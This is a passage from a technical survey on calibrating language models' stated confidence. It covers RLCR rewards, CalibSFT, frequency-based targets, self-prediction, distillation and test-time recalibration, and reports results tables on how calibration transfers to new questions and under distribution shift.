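|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR was nearly as accurate on HotpotQA as training on correctness alone, and much better calibrated. On the unfamiliar tasks, RLCR halved the untrained model's ECE to 0.21, which is still large, while correctness-only training increased ECE.

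RLCR's advantage over a classifier also depends on the task. When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 math problems instead, both methods had an ECE of 0.10 on math, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR). On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the classifier and 0.49 for correctness-only training without a classifier.

RLCR's calibration gains seem to come mostly from its reward, not from its prompt, which asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA to skip this analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. Its replies also became 55% shorter on HotpotQA and 40% shorter elsewhere. When they asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its HotpotQA ECE fell only from 0.37 to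 0.34.

One suggested reason RLCR carries over to new tasks is that the model's accuracy changes during training, so its confidence has to keep adjusting. A target calculated before training stays fixed while the model changes. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

RLCR rates one answer at a time, so the confidence levels it produces for competing answers can still be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies per question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 1, though by less than when the model was trained only for correctness.

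### Three answers in one reply

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to a list. In Multi-Answer RLCR, the model writes $K$ different answers after a single chain of reasoning and states a confidence in each. The reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(s_i-c_i)^2.$$

The first sum counts the correct answers, and the second averages the squared errors of the confidences of all the listed answers. This reward depends on every listed probability, while the one Wang, Ma and Liu used for lists depends only on the first. The best list contains the $K$ answers most likely to be correct, each with its true probability of being correct.

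A separate reward for correct formatting requires the answers to be different. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences must also add up to at most 1. In the running example, a list with A at 0.45, B at 0.36 and C at 0.06 leaves 0.13 for answers not on the list.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on each of three datasets:

- DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and asks for possible diagnoses, several of which can count as correct.
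- HotpotQA, with one or both necessary paragraphs removed, has one correct answer per question.
- MBPP consists of short programming tasks, which different programs can solve.

They compared the lists with three separate replies from a model trained by ordinary RLCR.

| Dataset | How the model gives three answers | Correct answers per set | Top-answer accuracy | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
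| DDXPlus | Three separate replies | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | One list | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | Three separate replies | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | One list | 0.27 | 0.19 | 622 |
| MBPP | Three separate replies | 0.89 | 0.27 | 518 |
| MBPP | One list | 1.38 | 0.48 | 251 |

The lists contained more correct answers than the separate replies on every dataset and used less than half as many tokens. The third column apparently counts repeated answers only once, since three replies that are each right 55% of the time would otherwise average 1.65 correct answers. On DDXPlus, only half of the separate replies' answers were distinct. Good lists require training. When Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses, it averaged 0.49 correct per set.

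The fall in top-answer accuracy on DDXPlus, from 0.55 to 0.43, is a serious problem for anyone who will act on only one diagnosis. One possible reason is that a list gets the same reward whether the right answer comes first or third, as long as each answer keeps the same confidence.

Puri and colleagues measured set-level calibration by comparing the model's implied confidence that at least one answer is right with how often at least one was right. For HotpotQA, the implied confidence is the sum of the three answers' confidences $s_i$. For the other datasets it is $1-\prod_i(1-s_i)$, which treats the answers' errors as independent. Under this formula, confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 imply a 71% chance that the list contains a correct answer.

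| Dataset | Set ECE, list trained on correctness only | Set ECE, Multi-Answer RLCR | Top-answer ECE, single-answer RLCR | Top-answer ECE, Multi-Answer RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Calibration was very good on DDXPlus and still poor on MBPP, and on HotpotQA it was hardly better than without the confidence penalty. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. On HotpotQA, fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been much lower. The totals can't have been exactly 1 on every question, because that would have given a set ECE above 0.70.

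The reward gives the model little incentive to stop doing this. Suppose three answers have true chances of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08 of being correct, and the model states 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Correcting all three would raise the expected reward by only 0.06, while adding one correct answer to a list raises it by about 1.

### Habitual confidence values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers the model writes, and most models write very few different ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per math question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its replies, and gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

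They showed mathematically why this slows training. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the model writes number $k$, $u_k$ the expected reward for writing it, and $\bar u$ the average over all the numbers the model might write. The model computes each probability from an internal score, and training pushes the score for $k$ in proportion to

$$\pi_k\,(u_k-\bar u).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 95% with probability 0.98 and 30% with probability 0.02. Stating 30% would get 0.42 more reward on average, but the expected gradient toward it is only 0.008. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be about 13 times as large. With eight sampled replies per question, there is an 85% chance that none of them includes the 30% estimate.

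Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. When the target is 30%, cross-entropy pushes up the score of "30%" in proportion to $1-\pi_k$, so the push is strongest when the model rarely writes it.

Even after Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its average confidence was only about 10 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, while its accuracy was 39 points lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 replies to each of 36,915 math questions and set each reply's target halfway between the accuracy target and the reply's own correctness (1 or 0). If 27% of the replies to a question are correct, the accuracy target is 0.27 for every reply, while CalibSFT's target is 0.635 for the correct replies and 0.135 for the wrong ones. CalibSFT's targets still average 0.27 over all the replies.

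Most of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues chose the same number of replies for every target value, for a total of 34,900. The loss covered the confidence in every reply, but the reasoning and answer only in correct replies. The table shows averages over eight math benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, math | AUROC, math | ECE, math | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
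|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

On math, the two methods reduced ECE by the same amount, but only RLCR raised accuracy. On the other benchmarks, CalibSFT alone had lower ECE than RLCR alone, but its AUROC fell below the untrained model's. Combining the methods gave the best calibration and ranking on both math and the other benchmarks, though the combination also had more training than either method alone, which may explain some of the gain. Adding CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for four other reinforcement learning methods.

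Training on equal numbers of low and high confidence targets broadens the range of confidence a model expresses, but it can make the model underconfident on easy questions. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B is right about 95% of the time, CalibSFT alone raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306. Running RLCR afterward reduced ECE to 0.028.

A supervised first stage can also make answers less accurate. Damani and colleagues tried one before RLCR on math, using 500 solutions with uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. ECE on unfamiliar tasks improved from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the other benchmarks rose slightly. Their model generated its own training replies, except for the confidence values, which may explain why it lost less of its existing ability.

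### How rewards compare with frequency targets

The methods differ in the information they need and in what a perfectly trained model would report.

| Method | Correct answers needed | When the model samples replies | Best possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement target | None | Before training | How often the model gives each answer |
| Corrected-frequency target | For a sample of questions | Before training | How often answers with that frequency are right |
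| Accuracy target | For every training question | Before training | The chance that a new attempt is right |
| RLCR | For every training question | Throughout training | The answer most likely to be right, with its chance of being right |

A model trained with RLCR can use more information than a corrected frequency, which gives a repeated mistake the same probability as a correct answer sampled equally often. Under RLCR, stating 98% for a wrong answer earns a reward of −0.96, so the model benefits from using any clue in the question or its reasoning that reveals the mistake, though it may not find one.

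The way developers select training questions can remove this opportunity. Wang and colleagues' RLCR runs discarded every question on which all eight replies were right or all were wrong. This filter makes sense when the reward is correctness alone, since eight equal rewards give no training signal, but with a confidence reward it removes the repeated mistakes on which high confidence does the most harm.

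It isn't clear which approach requires less sampling. Wang and colleagues generated about 1.85 million replies to build the CalibSFT targets. Their RLCR updates used about 82,000 replies (160 steps of 64 questions with eight replies each), plus those from the discarded questions. But the supervised stage used only a small part of its samples, and a developer can store those samples and train on them again, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate new replies as the model changes.

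Fine-tuning on fixed targets is also more predictable than reinforcement learning. Its loss has a known minimum, and masking excludes the answer text from the loss. Reinforcement learning is meant to change the answers. RLCR raised accuracy by 22 points on HotpotQA and by 6 points on Wang and colleagues' math benchmarks, but badly chosen rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero in other experiments.

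No published study seems to have compared RLCR with training on agreement or corrected-frequency targets, using the same model and data. The CalibSFT experiment comes closest, but it used the correct answer to every question to set its targets. Apparently, no one has tried training on corrected frequencies before RLCR either. This could give the model a wider range of confidence values using mostly unlabeled questions, leaving the labeled ones for the reward.

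## Whether learned confidence holds for new questions and under distribution shift

A model that gives calibrated probabilities on one set of questions may not do so on others. If a developer trains a model's confidence on TriviaQA, the mildest test uses TriviaQA questions that weren't in the training set. Other tests could change the subject to contract law, offer four options where the training questions had none, or ask for facts that only specialists know. The developer could also keep the same questions but fine-tune the model again after the confidence training, then test whether its probabilities are still calibrated.

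Calibration can fail in such tests even if discrimination doesn't. For example, a model might give half its answers 80% confidence and the other half 40%, and be right 80% and 40% of the time on the training source. If it splits its confidence the same way on a harder exam but is right only 60% and 20% of the time, AUROC stays at 0.71 but ECE rises from 0 to 0.20.

### Two things a model might learn

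A trained model bases its confidence on some features of the question and answer. Call them $\varphi$. At best, training teaches how often answers with those features are right on the training source:

$$s=P(\text{correct}\mid\varphi).$$

If new questions have the same features as the training questions but in different proportions, the confidence stays calibrated, because answers with each set of features are still right as often as they were in training. Calibration fails when answers with the same features are right more or less often than before.

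The model might learn which kinds of question tend to be hard. If it gets 80% of geography questions and 40% of sports questions right, it can learn to state those two numbers. Those results don't cover contract law, so its confidence there would be little better than a guess. The model might instead learn to estimate its own uncertainty, for example from internal activity that shows whether one answer clearly dominates. This could carry over to law if dominant answers are right about as often there as in training.

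Either would give calibrated confidence on new TriviaQA questions, so the mildest test can't tell them apart. Other controls can.

| Control | If the model recognizes hard questions | If the model reads its own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict accuracy from simple features, such as the number of digits | The features do as well as the model | The features do worse |
| Train a second model on the first model's record | The second model does as well | The second model does worse, even if it is more capable |
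| Change the first model's answers by further training | Its confidence stays the same | Its confidence follows the new answers |

### GPT-3 on unfamiliar arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They divided the problems into narrow types, such as additions with a certain number of digits. GPT-3 answered 100 random examples of each type, and the share it got right became the target confidence for every problem of that type. The weakness of this method is that an easy problem such as 10 × 10 gets the same low target as harder multiplications of the same type.

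The roughly 10,000 training examples were mostly addition and subtraction problems. One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These were easier for GPT-3 than the training problems. The other test used multiplication and division problems, which were harder for it. Lin and colleagues scored confidence in the original GPT-3's answers throughout, so training could not affect accuracy. In the table, calibration error is similar to ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

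| Source of confidence | Brier, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer text, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
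| Same number every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated confidence was the best of the four on questions with several right answers, though it was too low because the model had learned from harder problems. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a constant chosen on the training set and had the highest calibration error.

The constant's scores imply that GPT-3 got about 58% of the first test right and 18% of the second. A constant set to those figures would have had Brier scores of 0.244 and 0.146. Compared with these scores, the trained model's confidence was informative on the first test but not clearly on the second. But another table in the paper gives the trained model scores of 0.290 and 0.127, which would make its confidence informative only on the second test. The experiment is therefore only moderate evidence of transfer.

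Lin and colleagues also tested whether simple features could explain the results by predicting accuracy from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. These predictions were worse than the trained model's on both tests, but only slightly on the first (0.297 against 0.290). Putting 50 examples in GPT-3's prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning it. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 already had useful internal features and needed only to learn how to report them.

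### Predicting success from 30 samples

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering a question, whether they could answer it. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. This has the same effect as an accuracy target of 20/30.

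An extra output layer produced the prediction. Having the model write a percentage instead showed no major benefit on unfamiliar tasks in early experiments. The next table gives the largest model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on four of the five tasks. AUROC here measures how well the prediction separates questions the model gets right in more than half of its samples from the rest.

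| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

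The trivia-trained model's predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On arithmetic, it was still good at distinguishing questions it would answer correctly from those it would miss, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the model also trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it predicted that it would get almost every question wrong.

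GSM8K is the only task that was new to both versions. Training on more tasks improved the ranking there, but it also shifted predictions from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be underconfident, or overconfident, on a new task. Larger models transferred better than smaller ones.

### Later tests of frequency-trained models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also show partial transfer. The most direct evidence on answer frequencies comes from Xi and colleagues, who trained models on TriviaQA with agreement targets. Training cut the models' ECE by more than half on other question sets, but their ECE there was still more than three times as high as on new TriviaQA questions. This shift is fairly mild, since all the sets consist of factual questions.

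RLCR and the Llama model from Jang and colleagues, both trained on correctness, were also less well calibrated on questions unlike those in their training data, though still better calibrated than before training. Cacioli's MMLU result is harder to interpret because the answer format changed.

Success on held-out data can also depend on which parts of the task are new. Calibration Fine-Tuning's prompts specified every distribution, including the new ones, and GLiDE's wide range of training tasks may have made the leaderboard's new domains more familiar.

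### New subjects, formats and unanswerable questions

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested several shifts with the same method in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*. They graded about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 benchmarks and trained Llama-2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to predict whether each answer was right. The training target was one right-or-wrong outcome per question, not a frequency. The trained model read the finished answer and gave a probability of "yes" or "no".

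Kapoor and colleagues used training data with almost no social science, but the confidence estimates worked about as well on social science questions from MMLU as on other subjects. Changing the question format mattered more than changing the subject. They trained some models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on the same kind of questions without options, then did the reverse. The trained models often beat untrained ones in both directions, but going from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder. A small classifier on top of a frozen model failed at this, but training the model's own weights through an adapter succeeded.

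The trained models also gave lower confidence than untrained models did on questions with no known answer, while their confidence on answerable questions stayed calibrated. This is useful because a model can't learn from its success rate on unanswerable questions, since none of its answers can count as correct.

The method needed only about 1,000 graded answers to beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. Average ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.108 when training included a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

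A change of format can hurt calibration even in models with no confidence training. Kadavath and colleagues' models gave well-calibrated option probabilities on MMLU. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and made calibration much worse, because the models rarely chose that option. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

### What the controls found

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of their models' confidence came from recognizing hard questions. In the training data, they replaced each answer with an incorrect one but kept the original label, so only the question could help predict the label. For example, if the model had correctly answered "Melbourne", the altered data might show "Sydney", still labeled "correct".

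A model trained this way did about as well as the classifier on a frozen model, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Recognizing hard questions therefore explains part of the result. The rest doesn't necessarily come from the model's access to its own uncertainty, since a model can also judge an answer by what it knows about the subject.

A comparison between models supports that explanation. After training, Mistral 7B was better at telling which of Llama-2 7B's answers were right than Llama-2 7B was. A model evidently doesn't need access to another model's internal state to judge its answers. The result doesn't rule out that such access helps, because Mistral is the stronger model and its knowledge could outweigh any advantage Llama has in judging itself. Kadavath and colleagues had also compared models this way, and *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024)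 describes their results as mixed but generally positive for self-knowledge.

Another approach is to control for difficulty statistically. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 replies per question and includes the share of correct replies in its regressions, so an internal signal counts as informative only if it adds information beyond the question's success rate. The same check would suit models trained on answer frequencies, since a high AUROC across questions may reflect only differences in difficulty.

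### Whether a model can predict its own answers

A model trained on agreement targets has to predict its own behavior. Its access to its own internal state should matter more for this than for predicting correctness, which also depends on facts about the world that another model may know better.

Binder and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model about its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second character it would write or whether it would choose one of two given options. The model had to answer without reasoning first. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, trained other models on the same behavior, and tested them all on new datasets.

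Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't seem to help a model predict the other's behavior, since accuracy leveled off after about 10,000 examples.

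The self-trained models also predicted how often they would give less common responses. Suppose a model, when asked for an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second character of its answer with probability 0.70. On a test like this, the average gap between Llama's predictions and its actual frequencies fell from 0.230 before training to 0.087 after. GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior had a gap of 0.213. The training examples contained only the most likely response, so Llama could not have learned the frequencies from them.

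This is encouraging for agreement targets, but the responses were short. The models did no better than guessing the most common response when predicting the length of a reply, the sentiment of a movie review or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its first few words, which would not work for a long trace. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer (74.5% accuracy for Llama and 76.5% for GPT-4o).

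In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested, without any fine-tuning, whether models could predict the outcome of their own longer reasoning. They gave models 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions. For each, they averaged the model's probabilities for the two actions over ten reasoning traces. They then asked the model to predict, without reasoning, which action it would eventually choose, and separately to choose directly. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the averages than its direct choices were. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

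This test is the closer of the two to what a model trained on trace frequencies has to do, which is predict the outcome of reasoning in one pass. But it used KL divergence, which penalizes confident misses heavily, so a prompt that only made GPT-5.2 less certain could have reduced the divergence too. Dilemmas also have no answer key, so the test can't show whether predicted agreement matches accuracy.

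### When recorded frequencies go out of date

Fine-tuning changes the model whose answers produced the targets. In the running example, the correct answer B appears in 27 of 100 traces. If training makes the model answer B in 50 of 100, the recorded accuracy target of 0.27 is too low. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same problem for a model that both answers questions and rates its answers, where the correctness labels change as the model trains.

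The effect on calibration has a simple lower limit. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}\ \ge\ \bigl|\overline{\mathrm{conf}}-\mathrm{acc}\bigr|.$$

If a model learned its old success rates perfectly while its accuracy changed by 10 points, its ECE would be at least 0.10. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.6 points, so outdated targets would have added little calibration error. In Cacioli's experiment, Gemma's accuracy fell by 7.5 points. RLCR raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 22 points, which would make targets from before training nearly useless.

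An accuracy target goes out of date as soon as further training changes the model's success rate. An agreement target can go out of date even if accuracy stays the same, for instance if A's frequency rises from 0.62 to 0.80. A corrected-frequency target for a particular answer lasts longer. If the old traces implied a 45% chance that A is right, that estimate still holds after more training, because whether A is right doesn't depend on the model. But the correction map may no longer fit new traces, since an answer that reaches a frequency of 0.80 only after training may be right less often than answers that had that frequency before.

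Keeping the answers fixed avoids the problem. Kapoor and colleagues did this by using the original model to answer and the trained one only to estimate confidence. A developer who wants one model for both can sample new answers to the training questions after fine-tuning, compute new targets and train again, though the extra sampling takes more compute.

Confidence might also adjust by itself if the model has learned to read its own state. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. Its self-predictions at least partly followed the change, although it had no training on predictions about the new behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, it predicted the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The experiment tested predictions about simple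 properties of a response, not confidence that the response was right.

### Distillation can teach unearned certainty

Further training can also overwrite learned confidence directly. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a reply and a teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. In the versions they tested, the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. This help improves the targets for the reasoning but also makes the teacher almost certain of the answer. If the reply includes a stated confidence, the student learns to state the teacher's near-certainty without having that help.

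For example, a model might solve a problem 27% of the time unaided (as the student) and 95% of the time when shown the solution (as the teacher). The student's confidence should then be 27%, not the teacher's 95%. The table shows the effect of distillation from demonstrations on science questions and on a test of software tool use.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | ECE before | ECE after |
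|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0% | 49.1% | 0.897 | 0.972 | 0.587 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7% | 67.6% | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.324 | 0.321 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8% | 45.2% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.492 | 0.429 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 54.4% | 67.6% | 0.911 | 0.981 | 0.367 | 0.304 |

After distillation, average confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose more, so ECE fell. The models were still badly overconfident, but these figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

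The harm to ranking was clearer. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen on the tool test, this rate fell from 0.396 to 0.085, presumably because nearly every answer now had the same confidence. The rate also fell for Olmo on science but rose in the other two cases.

The remedy replaces the confidence in each training reply with the share of correct replies the student gives when it answers the question several times. These answers are sampled during training, so the targets can change as the model does. Eight replies per question were enough. After this training, ECE was 0.266 and 0.228 for Qwen and 0.176 and 0.177 for Olmo, and accuracy was about the same as or higher than after ordinary distillation.

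Qwen's confidence on science then averaged 38.2%, while its accuracy was 50%. Its accuracy had risen from 31% during training, and its confidence may have lagged behind, still reflecting success rates from partway through.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with RLCR on the same data. For this comparison, they combined the accuracy targets with a form of distillation that uses feedback on the student's attempts. On science questions, Qwen's ECE was nearly the same with both methods (0.141 with accuracy targets, 0.143 with RLCR), but its accuracy was 80.3% with accuracy targets and 65.8% with RLCR. The distillation probably accounts for much of the difference in accuracy, because accuracy was 80.6% with distillation alone.

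One test of transfer to a new domain trained Qwen on tool use and evaluated it on chemistry. ECE was 0.599 after ordinary distillation and 0.358 with accuracy targets. The untrained model's ECE on science questions was already 0.587, so ordinary distillation seems to have left the existing miscalibration in place, although the paper calls this result a collapse. The benefit of accuracy targets partly carried over to chemistry.

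They then trained the tool-use models further on chemistry, where ECE was 0.513 with ordinary distillation and 0.126 with accuracy targets. This shows that a model can learn calibrated confidence in a second domain, but the models would have to be tested on tool use again to see whether they stay calibrated there.

### Recalibrating on the new questions without labels

Another response to distribution shift is to keep adjusting the model as new questions arrive. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) proposes SECL, which does this without needing the correct answers. It uses the model's judgment of whether its own answer is correct as the target, on the assumption that this judgment is more reliable than the confidence the model states.

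SECL first records the model's stated confidence. It then asks the original model whether the answer is true or false, and repeats the question for rival answers. With $P(a)$ as the probability of "True" for the model's answer and $P(d_k)$ for each rival, the target signal is

$$\frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{e^{P(a)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{P(d_k)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. As in DINCO, the rivals correct for a model's tendency to accept any answer it sees. If the signal and the stated confidence differ clearly, SECL trains a small adapter to reduce the difference in small steps. With a stated confidence of 0.90 and a signal of 0.30, the first target is 0.825.

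SECL saves computation by training only when the entropy of the model's output suggests that the questions have changed, and then for 50 questions at a time. Hedna and colleagues tested it on a stream of 2,000 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, in that order.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with SECL | AUROC before | AUROC with SECL | Brier with SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
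| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.251 |

ECE fell sharply for all four models, but the ranking of answers got worse for three of them. A model that assigned 50% to every answer would have a Brier score of exactly 0.25 whatever its accuracy. Gemma and Phi scored slightly worse than this, and the Llama models slightly better. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering confidence overall. DINCO, which involves no training, ranked answers better on all four models but needed about ten passes per question.

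The temperature largely determines average confidence. By the published formula, with a temperature of 0.7 and three rivals, the signal can't exceed 0.58, even if the model assigns a probability of 1 to its own answer being true and 0 to each rival. Hedna and colleagues set the temperature for each model in exploratory runs and then kept it fixed across datasets. Choosing it well presumably requires some questions with known answers, so the procedure as a whole may still need labels.

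The order of the datasets also affected calibration. In reverse order, ECE was 0.068 for the smaller Llama and between 0.149 and 0.189 for the other models, still better than without SECL. SECL also depends on the model judging its own answers well. For Qwen2.5-3B, the signal from these judgments was less well calibrated than the stated confidence, so SECL could not use it to improve that confidence.

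Hedna and colleagues also replaced the signal with agreement among ten sampled answers and left everything else unchanged. The smaller Llama's ECE rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 for the untrained model. Agreement was much higher than accuracy on these questions, and the model learned the same overconfidence. Agreement targets helped in Xi and colleagues' experiment, so the different results may be partly due to the questions. A quarter of this stream came from TruthfulQA, where a model may repeat the same misconception in every sample. A developer who uses raw agreement to adapt a model to new questions needs some questions with known answers to check whether the training helps.

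### Results by target and type of shift

In the table, calibration figures are ECE and discrimination figures are AUROC unless the cell gives another measure. The first number in each pair is for the model before training, except where noted.

| Study | Target | Test questions or change | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues, Llama-3B | Corrected frequency | New SocialIQA questions | ECE not measured | 0.545 to 0.784 |
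| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Agreement | New TriviaQA questions; other factual sets | 0.178 to 0.063; 0.542 to 0.236 | 0.825 to 0.876 on TriviaQA |
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy by question type | Easier and harder arithmetic | Calibration error 0.337 to 0.164 on easier; 0.094 to 0.190 on harder (first figures from answer probabilities) | AUROC not measured |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Accuracy | Trivia to four other tasks | Often poor, mostly underconfident | 0.864 on trivia, 0.606 to 0.928 elsewhere; no score before training |
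| Jang and colleagues, Llama-3B | Accuracy | GSM8K to MATH-500 | 0.473 to 0.178 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | One graded answer | New subjects and formats | Similar across subjects; often better than untrained after a format change | Same pattern |
| Binder and colleagues, Llama 70B | Model's own most likely response | New prompts | Gap from actual frequencies 0.230 to 0.087 | AUROC not measured |
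| Damani and colleagues | Reward for correctness and calibration | HotpotQA to six other datasets | 0.40 to 0.21 | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, updated during training | Tool use to chemistry; further training on chemistry | 0.599 to 0.358; 0.513 to 0.126 (first figures from ordinary distillation) | Strict ranking 0.230 to 0.662 after further training |
| Hedna and colleagues, Llama 3.2-3B | Model's judgment of its answer; agreement | Four benchmarks in sequence | 0.170 to 0.050; 0.170 to 0.432 | 0.510 to 0.587 with its own judgment |
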